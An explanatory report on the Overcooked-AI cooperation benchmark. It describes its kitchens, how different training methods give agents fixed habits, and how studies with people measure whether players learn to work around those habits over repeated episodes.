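# How people work around the habits of Overcooked-AI agents over repeated episodes

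## The game, its kitchens and its artificial partners

Overcooked-AI is a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked that researchers use to test how well artificial agents cooperate with people. Two cooks share a small kitchen drawn on a grid and try to deliver as many soups as they can before time runs out. In most studies, one cook is a person and the other is an agent, a program that learned the game beforehand. These agents have fixed ways of playing, and people who play with one often learn to work around its habits.

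Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the game to support their argument in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Programs that practised against copies of themselves had already beaten human experts at Go, but they argued that this success would not carry over to cooperation. In their example, a competitive agent plans for its opponent's strongest reply and expects 3 points, so a mistake by the opponent can only help, and the agent gets 7. When both players share one payoff, an agent that counts on its partner's best move expects 8 points but gets 1 if the partner does something else. The game has since become the usual test of zero-shot coordination, or playing well with a partner one has never met. Zhang, Liang and colleagues report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) that more than 700 papers on the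 subject use Overcooked.

### The rules

The original kitchens hold only onions, dishes and soups. Each player and each counter space can hold one item at a time. A player takes an onion from a dispenser, which never runs out, and drops it into a pot. Once the pot holds three onions, the soup cooks for 20 time steps. A player then fetches a dish, fills it from the pot and carries it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, so neither can do well at the other's expense. One soup takes nine pick-ups and put-downs, plus the walking in between, and the players may split that work in any way the kitchen allows.

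At every time step, each player chooses one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay still, or "interact", whose effect depends on what the player is facing. No action sends a message, so a player who intends to go left around a counter can show it only by going left. Two players heading in opposite directions through a narrow passage block each other.

An episode (some papers call it a round) is one timed game in one kitchen. Carroll and colleagues used 400 time steps, while Zhang and colleagues used 200. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) used 300 steps, which lasted one minute, and replaced the onions with tomatoes without otherwise changing the recipe. It reports deliveries rather than points, so its scores must be multiplied by 20 to compare them with those of other groups.

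The rules have changed a little over the years, so a reader comparing two studies should check which version each one used. The 2019 game had a single recipe, while the software's public page on PyPI, *Overcooked-AI*, describes soups of up to three ingredients. In the later version, players must also press "interact" once more to start the pot. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, found that this extra step noticeably changed the experience for human players, and they restored the automatic start. The kitchen in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) differs more from the original, with three cooking stations, two recipes, a timer on each order and a bonus for fast delivery.

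### The kitchens

A layout is the floor plan of a kitchen, and it determines how much the two players have to coordinate. The five layouts from 2019 are still the standard set.

Cramped Room is a single small room with one pot. Either player can do any job, but there is hardly space for both to work at once, so they need to agree on who moves out of whose way.

Coordination Ring is a loop, and the work takes both players back and forth between its bottom left and top right corners. Clockwise and anticlockwise work equally well, but the players must agree on one, because they meet head-on if they walk in different directions.

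Counter Circuit is also a loop, around a long middle counter. A player can make soup alone by carrying onions all the way round, and the direction matters, as it does in the Ring. A quicker method, which Carroll and colleagues describe as non-obvious, is for one player to put onions on the middle counter and the other to pick them up on the pot side. This saves time only if both players take part, because passing an onion that nobody collects is wasted work.

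In Asymmetric Advantages, each player has a separate room. The player on the left is far from the onions and close to the serving area, and the reverse is true for the player on the right. It makes sense for the right-hand player to fill the pots and the left-hand player to deliver. There are two pots, so they also need to work on the same one at the right moment.

In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the two players and fixes their roles. One has the onions and dishes, the other has the pots and the serving area, and neither can finish a soup alone. They cannot collide, but they must agree on what to pass across the counter and when, because a finished soup stays in the pot until a dish arrives.

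Yu and colleagues added two layouts in which the players must also choose a recipe. In Distant Tomato, an onion soup takes 20 steps to cook and a tomato soup takes 10. Both earn 20 points, but the tomatoes are so far away that onions are the better choice overall. A soup that mixes the two earns nothing, so the players have to commit to one ingredient. A player who prefers tomatoes can disrupt a partner who is cooking onions, and vice versa. Many Orders has three pots and three recipes: onion, tomato, and one onion with two tomatoes. Each player has a pot close by, and the third is in the middle. The players have to agree on what goes into each pot and who looks after the middle one.

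Good scores vary greatly between layouts. Yu and colleagues paired their agent with a program that imitates human play and recorded about 300 points per episode (15 soups) from one side of Asymmetric Advantages, 160 (8 soups) in Coordination Ring and 107 (just over 5 soups) in Counter Circuit. An average of raw scores would mostly reflect Asymmetric Advantages, the easiest of the three. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) avoids this by dividing each score by what self-play agents earn together in the same layout.

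### The artificial partners

The agents in these studies differ mainly in the partners they trained with. A player mostly needs to know how each kind of agent behaves in the kitchen, rather than how its training works or why it produces that behaviour.

A self-play agent (SP) trains only with copies of itself. It plays very well with another copy but often badly with a person, because people do things its copies never did.

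A population-play agent learns alongside other agents that are all learning at the same time. Strouse and colleagues point out that in a game with shared rewards these agents come to play alike, so the result is not very different from an agent trained by self-play.

Behavior cloning (BC) produces an agent that copies recorded human actions. Researchers use it mostly as a convenient stand-in for a person, but Carroll and colleagues had to add a rule that forced a random move to free agents that got stuck walking into each other.

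A human-model agent learned the game with one of these imitators as its partner, so it has at least trained with something that moves like a person. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of agent PPO_BC, and Strouse and colleagues call it BCP.

A Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) agent trains with a pool of independent self-play agents and earlier, weaker versions of them, so its partners differ in habits and skill.

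A Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) agent is trained with a similar pool of partners, but the pool is built with an added reward for variety. In principle, the agent should cope with a wider range of playing styles.

Yu and colleagues designed the Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) agent for people who have aims other than a high score. It was trained with partners that pursue the game's score and with partners that pursue invented preferences, such as a liking for tomatoes.

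Two other kinds of agent are less common. Scripted agents follow a rule written by hand, such as "keep putting onions on the counters". They are poor partners, but the experimenter knows their habits exactly. CECP, an agent developed by Zhang and colleagues, trained with a pool of partners across thousands of generated kitchens, then played the five standard layouts without having trained on any of them.

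### Habits and workarounds

A habit is a regularity in an agent's play that persists when it does not suit the partner. For example, an agent that only ever walks clockwise round Coordination Ring has no trouble with a copy of itself, but it collides on every lap with a person who walks the other way. Carroll and colleagues saw this in their self-play and population agents, which kept colliding with people until the person gave way.

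The direction of the lap is arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues compared what a group of self-play agents, each trained separately, did in the bottom left corner of the Ring when facing up with an onion in hand. Some moved up, which begins a clockwise lap, and others moved right, which begins an anticlockwise one. A player who has learned to work with one agent may therefore find the next one coming at them from the opposite side.

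A player who notices that the agent always goes clockwise may start going clockwise too. This is a workaround, a change in the player's own play that reduces the problems caused by an agent's habit. The agent has not improved, but the two stop colliding and deliver more soup.

Under these definitions, an agent that usually walks clockwise but turns round when it meets someone has a preference, not a habit. The same agent can have a habit in one job and none in another. Carroll and colleagues found that their human-model agent kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to a finished soup, even with a person in the way, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

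A workaround requires a change in how the player behaves. Someone who happened to walk clockwise from the start was lucky, and someone who only got quicker with the keys learned the game but nothing about the partner. The partner must also behave predictably enough to be worked around. One player in the study by Strouse and colleagues complained of chaotic partners and wrote, "I could not find a way to adapt to them." An agent that is stubborn in a predictable way may be easier to play with than one that does something new each time.

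### Frozen agents and agents that adapt

A frozen agent's parameters (the numbers that determine its choices) do not change during play, and it carries nothing over from one episode to the next. For example, in the study of human-agent pairs in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026), each person played 20 episodes of Cramped Room with the same frozen self-play agent. Papers on training also use the word "frozen", but usually for the partners that an agent practices with, not for the agent that people later play with.

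Many frozen agents can still respond to their partner during an episode because they have a memory that lasts until the episode ends. In an example from the Ring, Zhang and colleagues describe their agent holding an onion. If its partner is capable, the agent puts the onion in the nearest pot, but if its partner is weak, it uses the other pot, where the onion completes a soup. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* adapts more explicitly. It keeps a running estimate of its partner's type, checks that estimate against what the partner does next, and plays accordingly. If the estimate resets every episode, the agent is still frozen in the sense used here.

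An agent can adapt across episodes even if its parameters never change, so fixed parameters alone don't make an agent frozen. The agent in *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) starts with an empty record, adds each episode when it ends, discards the oldest, and uses the whole record to choose its actions. By the fifth episode it may play differently from the first because of what its partner did in between. When a team improves over several episodes with a frozen agent, the improvement comes from the person, who may have got used to the agent or just got better at the game. With an agent like CooT, it could come from either the person or the agent.

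### Score and preference

Studies of people and agents in Overcooked-AI measure the team score, in points or deliveries, and the preference rating, a player's report of which partner they would rather play with or how good a partner was. Strouse and colleagues asked players after every two episodes which of the last two partners they preferred, and how strongly. Yu and colleagues had players rank the agents by how much they helped. Zhang and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as adaptability and frustration, and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* uses a seven-point scale for how fluent the cooperation felt. These ratings measure different things, since a helpful partner can still be irritating.

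The score can also mislead. Yu and colleagues treat players' own feedback as the more fundamental measure because a person may be pursuing something other than points. A player who insists on tomatoes in Distant Tomato will score lower than one who cooks onions, however good the agent is. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, teams with the human-model agent and teams with the population-play agent delivered about the same amount of soup, but players clearly preferred the human-model agent.

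Workarounds are one possible reason for such a gap. The player who gives in and walks clockwise removes the collisions, and the score rises, but the player may not credit the agent because the player did the adjusting. The evidence from these kitchens needs to show what people do about an agent's habits over repeated episodes, and how that affects both the score and the rating.

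## How training gives an agent its habits

An agent learns Overcooked-AI by trial and error over millions of steps, doing more of whatever earned points. What earns points depends on the other cook. If every training partner filled the pots, the agent had no reason to learn to fill them. If every partner walked clockwise, it never had to get past someone coming the other way. So a good way to predict an agent's habits is to find out who it trained with and what those partners never did.

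Training methods differ mainly in which partners the agent trains with. We can compare them using J(π, π′), the average score that policies π and π′ earn together. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

### Self-play

A self-play run looks for the policy with the highest J(π, π), its score when paired with a copy of itself. Several policies can share the highest score. Strouse and colleagues give the example of two cooks who meet face to face and can pass each other in two equally good ways. A run settles on whichever way it happens to find.

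Once two copies of an agent trained together agree on a way of playing, they keep to it. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains that neither copy then gains by trying something different on its own, so the alternatives stop coming up. In a competitive game, by contrast, the opponent keeps looking for weaknesses, which keeps producing new situations.

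Jha and colleagues built a game much simpler than Overcooked to show how badly an arbitrary choice works with an unfamiliar partner. Two agents start on opposite sides of a small empty grid and earn points for standing on opposite target squares. One version has two pairs of targets, which gives four equally good solutions. Self-play agents from separate runs scored 0.083 when paired on the same grid they had trained on. Perfect play in the basic game earns 0.955 on the same scale.

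They also mapped where self-play agents walk in Counter Circuit. One agent always went clockwise, and the cook at the top did more of the work. Another went anticlockwise, and the cook at the bottom did more. These two agents struggled to play together, and self-play agents seemed to visit at most one of the two pots. A researcher can therefore expect a self-play agent to have a fixed direction, a fixed division of labour and a preferred pot. These can differ between agents because each training run starts from different random numbers (a different "seed"), so the researcher has to watch the particular agent to learn its habits.

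An easy way to see an agent's habits is to pair it with a copy of itself and count who does what. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, did this for 20 self-play agents in a kitchen called Large Room. On average, 80% of the recipe steps that a pair carried out were fetching onions or putting them in pots. Only 3% were scooping soup, and almost none were deliveries. The score alone would not show this habit. These agents cooked poorly, probably because this version of the game rewarded each step of the recipe, so a pair could earn points without ever serving a soup. Self-play agents in other studies do deliver.

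### A cloned person as the partner

Researchers train a human-model agent by freezing a behavior-cloned copy of human play and looking for the best response to it, the policy that scores the most points when paired with that copy. Because the copy never changes, they can treat it as part of the game environment during training.

The agent learns whatever earns reward with the clone, including ways to use the clone's mistakes. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) point out in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that training gives the agent an incentive to exploit the clone's biases. The agent explores situations that never came up in the recordings of people playing together, and there the clone may do something silly. For example, if the clone freezes whenever the agent stands at the serving area with an empty dish, the agent may learn a route that depends on the freeze, and it will keep that route with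 a person who doesn't freeze.

Clones are also trained on little data. Strouse and colleagues had five recorded games of 1,200 steps for each layout, and used half of them for the training partner and half for a separate test clone. Yu and colleagues compared the clones from the 2019 study with the people they imitate, using the share of onions each player put in the pot and the share of soups each player delivered. The clones covered only part of the human range. An agent trained with such a clone gets little practice with, for example, someone who only delivers soups.

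How much the clone helps depends on how good it is. Among agents trained for a single kitchen, those trained with a human model have scored higher with people than self-play agents. When Yang and colleagues trained agents for many kitchens at once, those trained with an ordinary clone did worse with simulated people than self-play agents did. The agents that did best were trained with a clone that started out as a competent self-play agent and then learned from the human recordings. Because this clone already knew the basics of the game, it could use the recordings to learn how people differ from a competent player.

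Even a good clone does not learn from one game to the next, though, so the agent never trains with a partner who gets better at the game or starts to step around the agent.

### Fictitious Co-Play

FCP replaces the single partner with a crowd. Strouse and colleagues trained their agent for a given layout in four steps:

1. Train 32 self-play agents separately. They differ only in the random numbers that set up their networks, so they can end up with different conventions.
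2. Save each of them three times: before any training, when it first reaches half of its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners, from hopeless to expert.
3. Freeze all 96.
4. Train one new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool. Only the new agent changes.

The different seeds are there to supply different conventions, and the saved versions, called checkpoints, supply different levels of skill. To find out how much the checkpoints contribute, Strouse and colleagues trained a second agent with only the 32 finished partners. They also tried varying the partners' networks, by making some much smaller and leaving out the memory in others. They tested all the agents with three kinds of partner that none had trained with: a clone of human play (the "human proxy"), a varied set of self-play agents, and untrained agents that act at random. These are the average deliveries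 per 540-step episode over the five layouts:

| Test partner | FCP | Without past checkpoints | With varied networks | Varied networks, no past checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Random agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the checkpoints, the agent delivered less than half as much soup with the human proxy, and almost none with a random partner. An agent that has only played with experts seems to rely on its partner to do a full share of the work. Someone playing for the first time would quickly notice this habit.

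Removing the checkpoints also cuts the pool from 96 partners to 32, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of pool size. But varying the networks recovered part of the loss without adding any partners (7.0 against 4.7), so variety matters as well as the number of partners. The human proxy is also a clone, with the weaknesses described above.

Adding checkpoints to a training pool varies its members' skill but not their jobs. Teiletche and colleagues built a small FCP pool from four self-play runs with three checkpoints each. By their count, the pool's members mostly fetched onions, as the self-play agents did. The agent that trained with this pool learned to scoop and serve soup instead. Of the recipe steps it carried out with new partners, 62% were scooping soup, 38% were serving it, and none were putting onions in a pot. With a scripted partner that filled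 and started the pots, the pair earned 150 points. With one that only fetched dishes and served, they earned 0, because both players waited for soup that neither was making.

The agent's habit is therefore often the opposite of its partners' habit, at least when it trains as a best response to them. Another method in the same study, CoMeDi, trains its final agent partly by copying the pool's members. That agent instead spent 68% of its steps putting onions in pots and rarely scooped soup. It earned 141 points with the partner that only served, but 81 with the one that filled and started the pots.

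Teiletche and colleagues had a language model describe different ways of playing, such as an "onion-to-pot master", and then write each one as a program. The agent trained with these programs loaded onions when its partner served, and served when its partner loaded. When the training pool had only one or two distinct partners, every agent scored about zero with at least one of the four test partners. The score with the worst partner rose sharply once the pool had three or more. They tested only with simulated partners, and results varied a lot between training runs.

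### MEP's diversity bonus

MEP's reward for variety is a bonus that the pool's members earn at each step while they train. It is a small number η times the entropy of the pool's average policy, where entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. Teiletche and colleagues write out how this entropy splits into two parts:

entropy of the average policy = average randomness of each partner + disagreement between partners

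Suppose two partners are in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring. If one always goes up and the other always goes right, their average policy is half up and half right, with an entropy of 0.69 that comes entirely from the difference between them. If each chooses between up and right at random with equal probability, the average policy and the bonus are the same, but the partners are identical. An agent would learn to handle both directions of travel from the first pair, but would learn from the second that people are unpredictable.

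The bonus also applies to single moves, so two partners who take different routes to the same onion dispenser count as different even though they are doing the same job. This may be why MEP did little to fix the problem in Large Room, where the MEP agent put an onion in a pot only 0.2 times per episode.

Once the pool is ready, MEP gives the agent more practice with the partners it does worst with. It ranks the partners from easiest to hardest and draws each in proportion to its rank, so in a pool of four the hardest partner appears in 4/10 of the episodes. Yu and colleagues found that, in their version of MEP, this worked no better than drawing all partners equally often.

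Zhang and colleagues measured the variety in these pools by replaying recorded situations to eight agents from each and calculating how much their choices disagreed, both on average and between the most similar pair. Across the five standard layouts, average disagreement was slightly higher in MEP's pool than in FCP's (0.336 against 0.309). But in Forced Coordination, two of MEP's eight agents were nearly identical, with a disagreement of 0.005. A pool of eight may therefore offer fewer than eight ways of playing, even if its average disagreement is high.

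### Hidden-Utility Self-Play

In all these pools except the language model's, the partners are trained to get a high score, so they can all end up with the same habit. Different seeds give different conventions only where two ways of playing are about equally good, as with the direction of a lap. In Distant Tomato, the long walk to the tomatoes makes onions clearly better, so every self-play run settles on onions. Yu and colleagues report that all the partners in their FCP pool learned to cook only onion soup, and the final agent then learned to do the same. When a person starts a tomato soup, this agent spoils it by adding an onion.

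HSP gets its partners with invented preferences from what Yu and colleagues call a hidden-utility game, in which two policies train together with different goals. The first, π_a, earns the game's normal points, R_t. The second, π_w, earns a private reward, R_w, that the first can't see. Training looks for a pair in which neither could do better for itself by changing alone:

- J(π_a, π_w | R_t) ≥ J(π_a′, π_w | R_t) for every alternative π_a′
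- J(π_a, π_w | R_w) ≥ J(π_a, π_w′ | R_w) for every alternative π_w′

Here J(· | R) is the average total when reward R does the counting.

There are endless possible private rewards, so Yu and colleagues keep to a simple kind:

R_w = φ · w

φ is a list that records which game events happened at this step, such as taking an onion from the dispenser, putting a tomato in a pot or delivering a soup. w is a list of weights, one for each event, and the reward is the sum of the weights for the events that happened. The game's own points are also on the list, with a weight of 0 or 1.

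The weights w below produce a partner that avoids onions. The combination is invented, but each weight has a value that Yu and colleagues allowed in Distant Tomato. All other weights are 0. The last two columns show what the partner earns if it supplies all three ingredients and the soup is delivered.

| Event | Weight | One tomato soup | One onion soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −5 | 0 | −15 |
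| Taking a tomato from the dispenser | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Putting an onion in a pot | −10 | 0 | −30 |
| Putting a tomato in a pot | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| The game's 20 points for the order | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | | 80 | −25 |

This partner gets a reward of 20 when someone else makes an onion soup, but it would rather stand still than touch an onion itself. It also gets a reward of 10 for putting a tomato in any pot, even one that already has onions in it. The agent training with it can't rely on it to leave a half-finished onion soup alone, so the agent does better by cooking tomatoes too.

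Other choices of w give stranger partners. The weight for spoiling a soup can be 0 or 10, so some partners are rewarded for spoiling soups. The weight for delivering a soup can be 0 or −10, so some avoid the serving area.

Yu and colleagues draw 36 lists of weights at random, choosing each weight independently from its two or three allowed values. This is a very small fraction of the 34,992 possible lists for Distant Tomato. However, one in nine of the possible lists penalises both taking onions and putting them in pots, so about four of the 36 should do so. For each list, they train a pair, keep π_w and discard π_a.

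Many of the 36 partners behave alike, because different weights can make the same behaviour the best choice. To remove the near-duplicates, Yu and colleagues count how often each event happens in each partner's games. They measure the difference between two partners by adding up the gaps between their counts, after dividing each event's gap by that event's highest count so that common events don't dominate. They pick one partner at random, then keep adding the one that most increases the total difference within the chosen group until they have 18. They then add 18 partners from an MEP pool, which consists of three checkpoints from each of six agents.

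Finally, they train one new agent with partners drawn at random from these 36. The agent earns the game's points plus some extra rewards for useful steps, and these extra rewards shrink as training goes on. It has a memory so that it can work out during an episode what its partner is trying to do.

Both halves of the pool and the filtering seem to help. In tests with partners cloned from human play, leaving out the MEP partners made the agent worse in Counter Circuit but made little difference in two simpler kitchens. Keeping all 36 biased partners enlarged the pool to 54 but lowered scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Duplicate partners do harm, presumably because the agent spends more of its practice on whatever they do.

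With cloned people as test partners, the finished HSP agent was no better than MEP in Counter Circuit (107 points against 109). The difference appeared with scripted partners that had strong preferences. These are some of the average scores:

| Layout | What the scripted partner does | FCP | MEP | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots | 15.6 | 20.1 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots half the time, delivers the other half | 177.9 | 180.4 | 234.6 |
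| Counter Circuit | Puts onions on counters | 63.7 | 88.9 | 107.5 |
| Coordination Ring | Puts dishes on counters | 94.4 | 100.2 | 115.4 |
| Many Orders | Puts tomatoes in pots half the time, delivers the other half | 329.1 | 328.1 | 324.5 |

The FCP agent averaged less than one soup per episode with the partner that only placed tomatoes, while the HSP agent averaged about 14. Yu and colleagues trained their own version of FCP with 36 partners instead of 96, but a bigger pool probably wouldn't have helped, because adding more cooks who all prefer onions doesn't produce one who prefers tomatoes. In Many Orders, where tomato soup is sensible to cook anyway, the three agents did equally well.

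The scripted partners were new to every agent, but more unfamiliar to some agents than to others. HSP attaches weights to events such as putting a tomato in a pot, so its random search should find tomato lovers. None of these events records where a player walks, so HSP's private rewards don't deliberately vary the direction of a lap. An HSP agent could still have a habit of circling in one direction.

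### Partners who change

Yu and colleagues also prove that for any policy that assigns a probability to each action in each state of the game, there is a hidden reward R_w for which that policy is one half of a stable pair in the hidden-utility game. In principle, then, a hidden reward can account for any partner of this kind. But the proof allows any reward, while the algorithm samples only weighted sums of a few events.

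The lemma applies to partners who are consistent and don't adapt, meaning they always act the same way in a given kitchen state, whatever happened before. A person who works around an agent doesn't act this way. In the first episode, they might stand in the corner of Coordination Ring with an onion and go right. In the fifth, in exactly the same situation, they go up because they have learned that the agent walks clockwise. No single rule from states to actions describes both choices. The lemma may apply again once the player has settled on the new route, but it doesn't cover the period in which they are learning.

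FCP and the human-model agents have the same gap because their training partners are frozen too. Strouse and colleagues present this as an advantage because the agent has to adapt to its partners and can't expect them to adapt to it. That is a good reason to expect fewer stubborn habits, but it prepares the agent for someone who never gives way, and people often do. When both players try to follow the other's direction, they could keep getting in each other's way, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. These simulated tests wouldn't reveal this because the test partners don't learn either.

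### Training across many kitchens

Cross-environment cooperation (CEC), from Jha and colleagues, goes back to self-play with a single partner but varies the kitchen. Their generator takes the walls from one of the five standard layouts, places the pots, onions, dishes and serving areas at random, and sometimes turns the whole kitchen by 90 degrees. It can make up to 1.16 × 10^17 kitchens. The agent trains in these for 3 billion steps, but never in the five original layouts.

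An agent trained in only one kitchen can learn a fixed sequence like "go to the third square from the left and interact". That sequence fails when the pot moves, so a CEC agent, which trains in many kitchens, has to learn to look for the pot. Jha and colleagues tested single-kitchen agents in 100 new kitchens, and all of them scored zero.

More surprisingly, the variety of kitchens also helped with new partners. In the grid game with two targets, CEC agents from separate runs scored 0.931 together on an arrangement they had never trained on, close to the perfect score of 0.955. In Counter Circuit, a CEC agent spread its time over the kitchen, mostly near both pots, both onion piles, the dishes and the serving area. Jha and colleagues caution that an agent moving at random would also cover the kitchen evenly. The stronger evidence is that the CEC agent could play with both the clockwise and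 the anticlockwise self-play agents.

CEC agents also bumped into people less than the other agents did. Jha and colleagues think keeping out of the way is a general rule that helps in almost any kitchen. But it can become a habit that loses points when the agent makes room for a partner who is heading for the wrong place.

Agents trained with CEC still form conventions. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the separately trained agents that split between clockwise and anticlockwise laps in Coordination Ring were CEC agents. They also split in Counter Circuit. When holding an onion just below the right-hand pot and facing left, some preferred to move left, while others preferred to turn up towards the pot or interact. In a separate foraging game, two players score only if they go to the same one of two goals. CEC agents coped well with goals in new places, but scored lower with partners from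 a different training run. A new layout forces an agent to find its way again during training, but its partner is still a copy of itself, which always chooses the same goal.

In CECP, Zhang and colleagues bring back the pool of training partners. They train several CEC agents separately, save early, middle and late versions of six of them, and freeze these 18 versions as partners. A new agent then trains with them across the generated kitchens. It also has to predict the game's next state, which it can only do well if it anticipates its partner's move.

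Combining the two kinds of variety is difficult. Jha and colleagues tried it with E3T, which makes the training partner act partly at random. The combination scored 28 points on the five standard layouts, while CEC alone scored 131. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the prediction task from CECP clearly lowered its scores with new partners.

When paired with separately trained agents, CECP outscored the other methods on average across the five standard layouts. Its advantage may come from practising with partners in so many different layouts. It doesn't come from having more varied partners in any one layout, since the partners in CECP's pool disagreed about as much as those in FCP's (0.299 against 0.309) and less than those in CoMeDi's (0.429).

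CECP agents should have fewer fixed routes than self-play agents. They also adjust more than their choice of pot to a partner's skill. In Cramped Room, one agent moved out of the way more often when its partner was a beginner. Zhang and colleagues could infer the partner's stage of training from the agent's internal state, and they did so more accurately as the episode went on. But each partner in the pool stays at the same stage throughout training, so the agent meets clumsy partners and competent ones, but never a partner who is clumsy in the first episode and competent by the fifth.

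## Designing play in which people can learn a partner

To find out what happens when an agent's partner learns from one game to the next, researchers have to watch people play and give them a chance to learn. Someone who plays with an agent for one minute may notice that it always walks clockwise, but has little time to adapt. So the first thing to check in any study with people is how many times each person played with the same agent in the same kitchen.

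To learn a partner's habits, a player has to keep playing with the same trained network, since habits differ between training runs. Carroll and colleagues gave each player one kind of agent for all five kitchens, but they had trained a separate agent for each kitchen. Players therefore started each new kitchen with a partner whose habits they had never seen.

The table below gives the number of these meetings in eight studies. One of the studies has not appeared earlier in this report. In *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (2022), Shih, Ermon and Sadigh had people play Overcooked twice with each agent.

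| Study | What each person played | Games with one agent in one kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 people; one kind of agent, one 400-step game in each of five kitchens | 1 |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 people; 20 one-minute episodes over five kitchens, with five kinds of agent | 0 or 1 |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | 119 people; three four-minute games in one kitchen, one with each agent | 1 |
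| Zhang and colleagues | 73 people; one 200-step episode with each agent | 1 |
| Shih and colleagues | Two games with each agent | At most 2 |
| Yu and colleagues | 60 people; free play with four agents in one kitchen, then 24 scored games | 6, plus free play |
| Wang and colleagues | 36 people; 32 rounds of Coordination Ring, in four blocks with one agent each | 8 |
| McDonald and Gonzalez | 20 episodes of Cramped Room with one agent | 20 |

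### What each design can show

In four of these studies, no participant played a second game with the same agent in the same kitchen. These studies can show which agent does best with a first-time partner, but not whether its lead would last. An inflexible self-play agent might score badly in the first game and catch up by the fifth, once the player has learned which way it moves.

Carroll and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave everyone the five kitchens in the same order. This makes comparisons between agents fair, since everyone played each kitchen at the same point. But players had already played four games by the time they reached the last kitchen, so differences between kitchens may partly reflect practice.

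Strouse and colleagues shuffled the order of the kitchens. Each person played four episodes in each kitchen, each with a different kind of agent drawn at random from five. A person therefore met each kind about four times on average, always in a different kitchen. One network played all five kitchens, so a player might come to recognise a general habit, such as standing still when someone is in the way. But they could not learn an agent's usual route through a kitchen and use that knowledge in a later game.

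*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* used games of 2,400 steps, six times as long as those in the 2019 study, partly to see how agents adapt within a game and partly to make the scores less random. A player could find a workaround in the first minute and benefit from it for the next three. A single total mixes play before and after the change, so a researcher would have to split the score by minute to see it. Shorter games have the same problem, since Carroll and colleagues saw people learn within one episode to keep out of an agent's fixed delivery route.

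In the study by Yu and colleagues, each person stayed in one kitchen and played six scored games with each of four agents, three from each starting position. Starting position matters most in Asymmetric Advantages, where it largely decides the player's job, so players there had only three scored tries at each job with each agent. Before the scored games, all participants had played with every agent for as long as they liked, so some had probably practised much more than others.

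Wang and colleagues came closest to studying workarounds. Each player spent eight consecutive rounds of 200 steps with one agent, about five minutes in all, before moving on to the next. Three of the four agents (BC, MEP and HSP) were frozen, while CooT could draw on up to five earlier rounds. The paper reports human scores as averages for each agent, so readers can see which team did best but not when it improved.

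McDonald and Gonzalez used 20 episodes, which leaves more time for a learning curve to appear, but a researcher would need a second group of players to separate learning the partner from learning the game.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which introduced the CoMeDi training method, compared four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring and asked the players for ratings on a seven-point scale. Other designs could borrow its practice of showing scores next to two reference values, the average for a person playing alone and the average for a person playing with an expert human partner. If a team scores less than a person alone, the partner is getting in the way. If the score then rises above the solo average over several rounds, the player may have learned to work around the partner.

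### Who plays with whom, and in what order

Carroll and colleagues used a between-subjects design, in which each person meets only one kind of agent, so nothing a player learns from one kind can affect their play with another. The drawbacks are that differences in skill between people add noise and that players can't compare their agent with another.

In a within-subjects design, each person plays with every kind of agent, which cancels out differences in skill between players and lets them state a preference. But workarounds carry over from one agent to the next. A player who has learned to walk clockwise with the first agent will probably start clockwise with the second. A second agent that also walks clockwise will then seem easy to play with, while one that walks the other way may do worse than it would with a complete beginner.

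Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the agents, as did the study with four-minute games. This spreads the carry-over among the agents on average, though a small study can still end up unbalanced by chance. With four agents, A to D, a researcher can ensure balance with just four orders: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each agent appears once in every place and immediately follows every other agent once. A study with 36 people would give each order to nine of them.

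Players also need to know when they are playing with the same partner again. Wang and colleagues identified the agents only by colour, and neither the players nor the experimenters knew which algorithm each colour stood for. This suits studies of learning, because a player can remember what the orange cook did without knowing what kind of agent it is. The colours should differ from player to player, so that no agent is always orange.

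Telling people that their partner is a program can also change how they play. Carroll and colleagues told their players, and found that in many games the player mostly watched the agent or got in its way. They suspected that these people were testing the agent's limits. They excluded these games and the broken ones, 41 of a possible 300. The human-model agent's lead over the self-play agent was statistically significant with those games excluded (p = .01), but just missed significance when the uncooperative ones were put back in (p = .06). Researchers should therefore write the rule for excluding games before seeing any scores.

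### Exploring and scoring

People who deliberately block an agent learn how it responds, but they also distort the score. Yu and colleagues put exploration and scoring in separate stages. In the warm-up stage, people played freely with the four agents, with no time limit, to explore how they behaved, then commented on the agents and ranked them. In the second stage, they had to score as many points as they could.

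People told to explore behave differently from people told to score highly. A person who is exploring has a reason to try the tomatoes, walk the wrong way round the Ring or stand in a doorway, so a researcher sees more of the agent's habits. But they have no strong reason to keep a workaround once they find it. Someone playing for points has good reason to keep it and to stop doing whatever the agent handles badly. Yu and colleagues noted that a person told to score highly may adapt to the agent, so they also counted each player's actions, such as passing onions across the middle counter.

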